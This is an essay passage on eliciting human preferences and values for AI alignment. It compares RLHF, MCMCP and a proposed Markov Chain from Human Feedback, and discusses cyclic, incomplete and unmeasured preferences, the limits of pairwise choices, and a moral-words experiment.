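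Cycles arise more easily in groups. If one person ranks the plans A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A linked chain can therefore cycle through the plans even though every participant is consistent.

### Markov Chain from Human Feedback

Koriyama and Liang try to make use of cyclic preferences when aligning an AI model. Ordinary RLHF fits a single reward to people's choices, which forces the preferences into a ranking. In June 2026, they proposed Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF), which keeps a separate number U(x, y) for how much people prefer output y to output x. This could be the log odds of choosing y. If the current output is x, the next one is y with a probability proportional to

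μ(y) × exp(U(x, y)),

where μ is again the model's reference distribution. Unlike MCMCP, the method has no separate acceptance step, and a model learned from earlier human comparisons supplies the preferences.

When the preferences fit a reward R, U(x, y) is R(y) − R(x). The current output's reward scales the weight of every possible next output by the same factor, so it cancels. Each step is then an independent draw from the RLHF distribution, μ(y) × exp(R(y)), so one step is enough.

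When preferences form a cycle, there is no reward to recover, and different methods give different answers. Suppose a model proposes plan A half the time and plans B and C a quarter of the time each, and people's preferences are like the voter's. The table shows the results of three methods. For RLHF, the reward is each plan's average log odds of being chosen over the model's proposals.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
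|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| RLHF with a single reward | 49% | 17% | 34% |
| MCMCP, with proposals from the reference | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| MCHF | 40% | 28% | 32% |

All three methods would agree if a utility function fitted the preferences. Koriyama and Liang prove that MCHF stays close to RLHF when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, and that it makes the main correction for the cycles after two steps. The same holds for Nash learning from human feedback, an earlier method that treats alignment as a game between two sets of outputs.

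If the reference distribution is uniform, the three-way cycle leaves MCHF's long-run shares at a third each, just as in MCMCP. Koriyama and Liang argue that the individual steps are still useful. In their example, a person wants one particular output out of three. Independent draws take three attempts on average to produce it. If each new output is the one most people prefer to the last, it takes two. However, it would also take two on average if the computer never repeated an output, so the example doesn't show much benefit from the cycle itself. They do prove that preferences can shorten the search in more general cases.

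MCHF is still only theory, and it needs a practical way to draw the next output given the current one. MCHF also wouldn't explain why choices form a cycle. A voter who thinks one minute too trivial to pay for and three people who disagree with each other can produce similar numbers, but the two cases call for different responses.

### When people can't decide

A choice between two items also forces an answer from someone who may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option but not consider them equally good. If they were truly indifferent, adding $1,000 to one option should make them choose it, but here it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were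 incomplete in this sense.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model the difference between an agonizing dilemma and a trivial one by adding up the evidence for each option separately. In their example, a person must choose whether a runaway trolley hits their mother or 1,000 strangers. Suppose the person's values give a weight of 0.45 to sparing the strangers and 0.40 to sparing the mother. If the choice is instead between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, the weights might be 0.05 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the weights, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it predicts the same choice probabilities for both.

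Researchers could give participants a "can't decide" button and keep the current item whenever someone presses it. Like a fixed tendency to stay with the current item, this slows the chain without changing its long-run shares, as long as the chance of pressing the button for a given pair doesn't depend on which item is current. Researchers would also learn which comparisons people find hard, and a follow-up question could distinguish conflict from indifference.

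In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learning program that could use reports of indecision needed considerably fewer questions. When the simulated people had to answer and settled their conflicts by habit or at random, accuracy fell a lot on some measures and modestly on others. These programs chose their own questions and fitted a model to the answers, so the reduction in questions may not carry over to a Markov chain.

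### How much someone cares

Many public decisions involve weighing one person's strong concern against another's mild one. MCMCP can't make that comparison, because its samples depend on the product of γ and utility. Asking the same questions again doesn't help, since how often people repeat an answer depends on the same product.

A person's choices can show how much they value one thing relative to another. Suppose a researcher fits Erin's choices and finds that γ × utility is 3 for a clean river and 1 for $100. For Farid, the numbers are 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each person's first number by their second cancels γ and shows that both value the river three times as much as $100. But Erin's larger numbers could mean either that she cares twice as much about the river as Farid does, or that she cares equally and answers more consistently.

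Using money as a common scale would make the two equal. But if Farid is poor, $100 means far more to him, so the river does too. We could also measure each person's consistency on easy questions, such as which of two lines is longer, and assume they are equally consistent on moral ones. I expect that assumption to fail often, because someone can judge lines carefully and still be torn about abortion.

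Harrison and colleagues point out that in a chain built from a group's choices, differences in taste add to the noise. A flat distribution of policies could therefore come from a group that doesn't care, one that answers carelessly, or one that disagrees strongly.

### Policies and duties as items

The computer can slightly lengthen a stick figure's neck, but a duty to keep promises has no similar parameter to adjust, and nobody has a ready-made space in which similar policies lie close together. A language model might provide a substitute by writing variations of a text.

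In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) built a chain of this kind to improve a language model's answers. The computer picks a random point in the current text, keeps everything before it and has the model write a new ending. It then uses a learned reward to accept or reject the new text. In MCMCP, a person would make that choice instead.

The proposals aren't symmetric, so we need to work out what such a chain would sample. A text of n words has n places to cut, each with a chance of 1/n. The chance of getting a particular new ending is the chance that the language model writes it after the words that remain. Putting these into the detailed balance equation, with the participant following the ratio rule, gives samples in proportion to

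length × probability that the model writes the text × exp(γ × utility).

Faria and Smith correct for length in their acceptance step. A participant can't do that, but the researcher could divide by length afterwards. Dividing by the probability the model gives each statement wouldn't work in practice, because the probabilities vary too much. If a statement contains ten unusual words, each ten times less likely than a common alternative, the model is ten billion times less likely to write it. The samples would therefore mix what the participant values with what the language model tends to write.

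The chain would also be slow. With texts of 50 words, only one proposal in 50 replaces the opening word. If the participant accepts a fifth of those, the opening word changes about once in 250 choices, or every 50 minutes if each new text takes 12 seconds to read. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes other ways to choose where to cut the text, such as favoring places where the model was uncertain or starting over from an empty text, and finds that none is best in all settings. Nearby texts may also have opposite meanings, since adding "not" to a policy can reverse its meaning.

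A deeper problem is that choices about single cases can miss values that concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose two kidneys become available in different weeks, and each time one patient from the north and one from the south need it. A participant wants each region to get one kidney. Asked about one week without knowing where the other kidney goes, they have no reason to favor either patient, because this kidney should go south if the other goes north, and north if the other goes south. The chain shows indifference, although the participant would strongly object to a rule that gave both kidneys to the north.

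Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from choices about single cases. They call these priorities inseparable, and their examples include proportionality and equal treatment. More trials or better proposals wouldn't reveal them. Participants would have to compare whole rules, for instance by looking at a summary of who gets the kidneys over a year. MCMCP could do this in principle, because an item can be anything people can compare. But with 100 such cases there are about 10³⁰ possible rules, so the researcher has to decide which features of a rule to vary. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly and using those to interpret their choices.

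### The study of moral words

Hsu and colleagues' experiment on moral words seems to be the only published use of MCMCP on a moral or political question. The applications of GSP that Cherep and colleagues list are all perceptual: musical consonance, singing, emotional speech, visual patterns, chords and visual aesthetics.

Hsu and colleagues recruited 251 people online in the United States. They linked each word to about ten others used in similar ways in texts. Each person completed four separate chains of 100 trials, choosing the word more relevant to morality in each trial. The analysis left out the 68 people who were neither liberal nor conservative.

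Conservatives chose words about purity significantly more often than words about any of the other four moral foundations, and liberals chose purity words significantly more often than words about loyalty or authority. The earlier research behind moral foundations theory had not found that conservatives favored purity so strongly over the other foundations, and Hsu and colleagues leave the reason to future work. When they counted each person as one observation, the overall difference between the two political groups was barely significant (χ² = 9.76, against a threshold of 9.49).

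The averages also don't show how much people differed. Conservatives gave purity an average share of 41%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Some of this variation may be chance, since a chain of 100 trials is too short to converge over 160 words, and the study had no catch trials to detect people who were guessing.

The ranking of individual words does not depend on γ, but the ranking of foundations can, because each foundation's share is the sum of its 32 words' shares. Suppose one foundation has one word with 10% of the probability and 31 that share another 10%, while a second has 32 words that share 24% equally. The second foundation comes up more often when γ = 1, but the first comes up more than five times as often when γ = 2.

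It's also unclear how much the experiment measured values. Someone who doesn't believe in sin could still consider "sin" more relevant to morality than "team". Asking people which principle they would act on in a described situation would come closer to measuring their values.

### Choices and values

Even if a researcher solved all these problems and had a perfect record of someone's choices, the record might not describe that person's values. This is disputed in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

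Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another, while a concept such as honesty or health also gives some of the reason for the ranking. They propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. An MCMCP choice records only the last stage. Two people might both reject a lie, one out of respect for the listener and the other for fear of being caught, but they would choose differently if the lie were undetectable.

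MCMCP participants often answer in about two seconds, so some choices may reflect habits or slips. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, and that preferences measured at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Researchers already check for drift, but making hundreds of choices between policies could also create a preference that the participant didn't have at the start.

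One alternative is to ask people about their values in words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you're choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend, you want it to be open, which is merely instrumental, and quiet enough for a real conversation, which reflects something you value.

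One study gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person and wrote their value on a card, and participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

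That result is encouraging as a measure of acceptance, but people can feel well represented by a card because a chatbot phrased it attractively. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, so the interviews may have shaped their values as well as recorded them. The final step was again a choice between two items. The researchers used PageRank to combine these judgments, a method from web search that scores items by the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

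There is still a good case for relying on choices. Almost everyone says they value both freedom and safety, but a choice between two concrete policies shows how much of one they would give up for the other. Choices are also easier to collect than numerical ratings, and Koriyama and Liang note that several widely used alignment methods treat them as more reliable. Even Flanigan and Si say they don't want to abandon choices.

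Inferring preferences from choices requires a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that, without such a theory, we can't tell from behavior whether someone is pursuing their preferences or acting against them. For example, a participant who misreads the question as "Which is worse?" will produce a valid chain of samples, but for the opposite preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor theories that treat people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought.

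An MCMCP researcher could apply this idea by running some chains in which participants answer quickly and others in which they must first give a reason. If the chains agree, the choices probably reflect more than habit. If they differ, the slower chains seem a better guide to what people would endorse, though people who think longer can also come up with better excuses. I think the most useful evidence would combine choices, to measure the trade-offs people make, with reasons, to show how far those trade-offs should extend to new situations.

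### Things people would never choose

The samples concentrate on the items people favor. Sanborn and colleagues intended this to save trials, but it is a drawback when the most important fact about someone's values is what they refuse to do.

The samples can't distinguish a policy a person finds unattractive from one they consider an atrocity. Suppose γ is 1. A policy whose utility is 8 below that of the policies the person usually chooses appears about once for every 3,000 appearances of a usual one. A policy whose utility is 80 below appears about once for every 10³⁵. In a chain of 1,000 choices, the most likely count for either policy is zero.

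The chain can visit a policy that the participant finds unacceptable. For example, a participant choosing between two policies, one of which involves torture, might never choose torture intentionally but press the wrong key on 1% of trials. The chain would then spend 1% of its time at the torture policy. An AI system that copied these proportions would choose torture once in every hundred decisions.

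The rejected proposals contain more information. If participants turn down a kind of policy 300 times out of 300, the chance of accepting it is probably below 1%. Under the ratio rule, that puts its utility at least 4.6/γ below that of the alternatives they saw. But this is only a lower limit on the gap, and it doesn't show whether some benefit could outweigh the objection.

To find out whether a participant would refuse a policy involving torture however many lives it saved, the researcher has to ask deliberately, keeping the torture in the policy and raising the number of lives saved until the participant accepts it or the numbers become absurd. A chain would rarely produce this series of questions, because each one starts from an option the participant has already rejected. Asking "Which is worse?" would send the chain towards rejected policies, but the answers would still rank those policies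 against each other without showing which ones the participant would refuse however many lives they saved.
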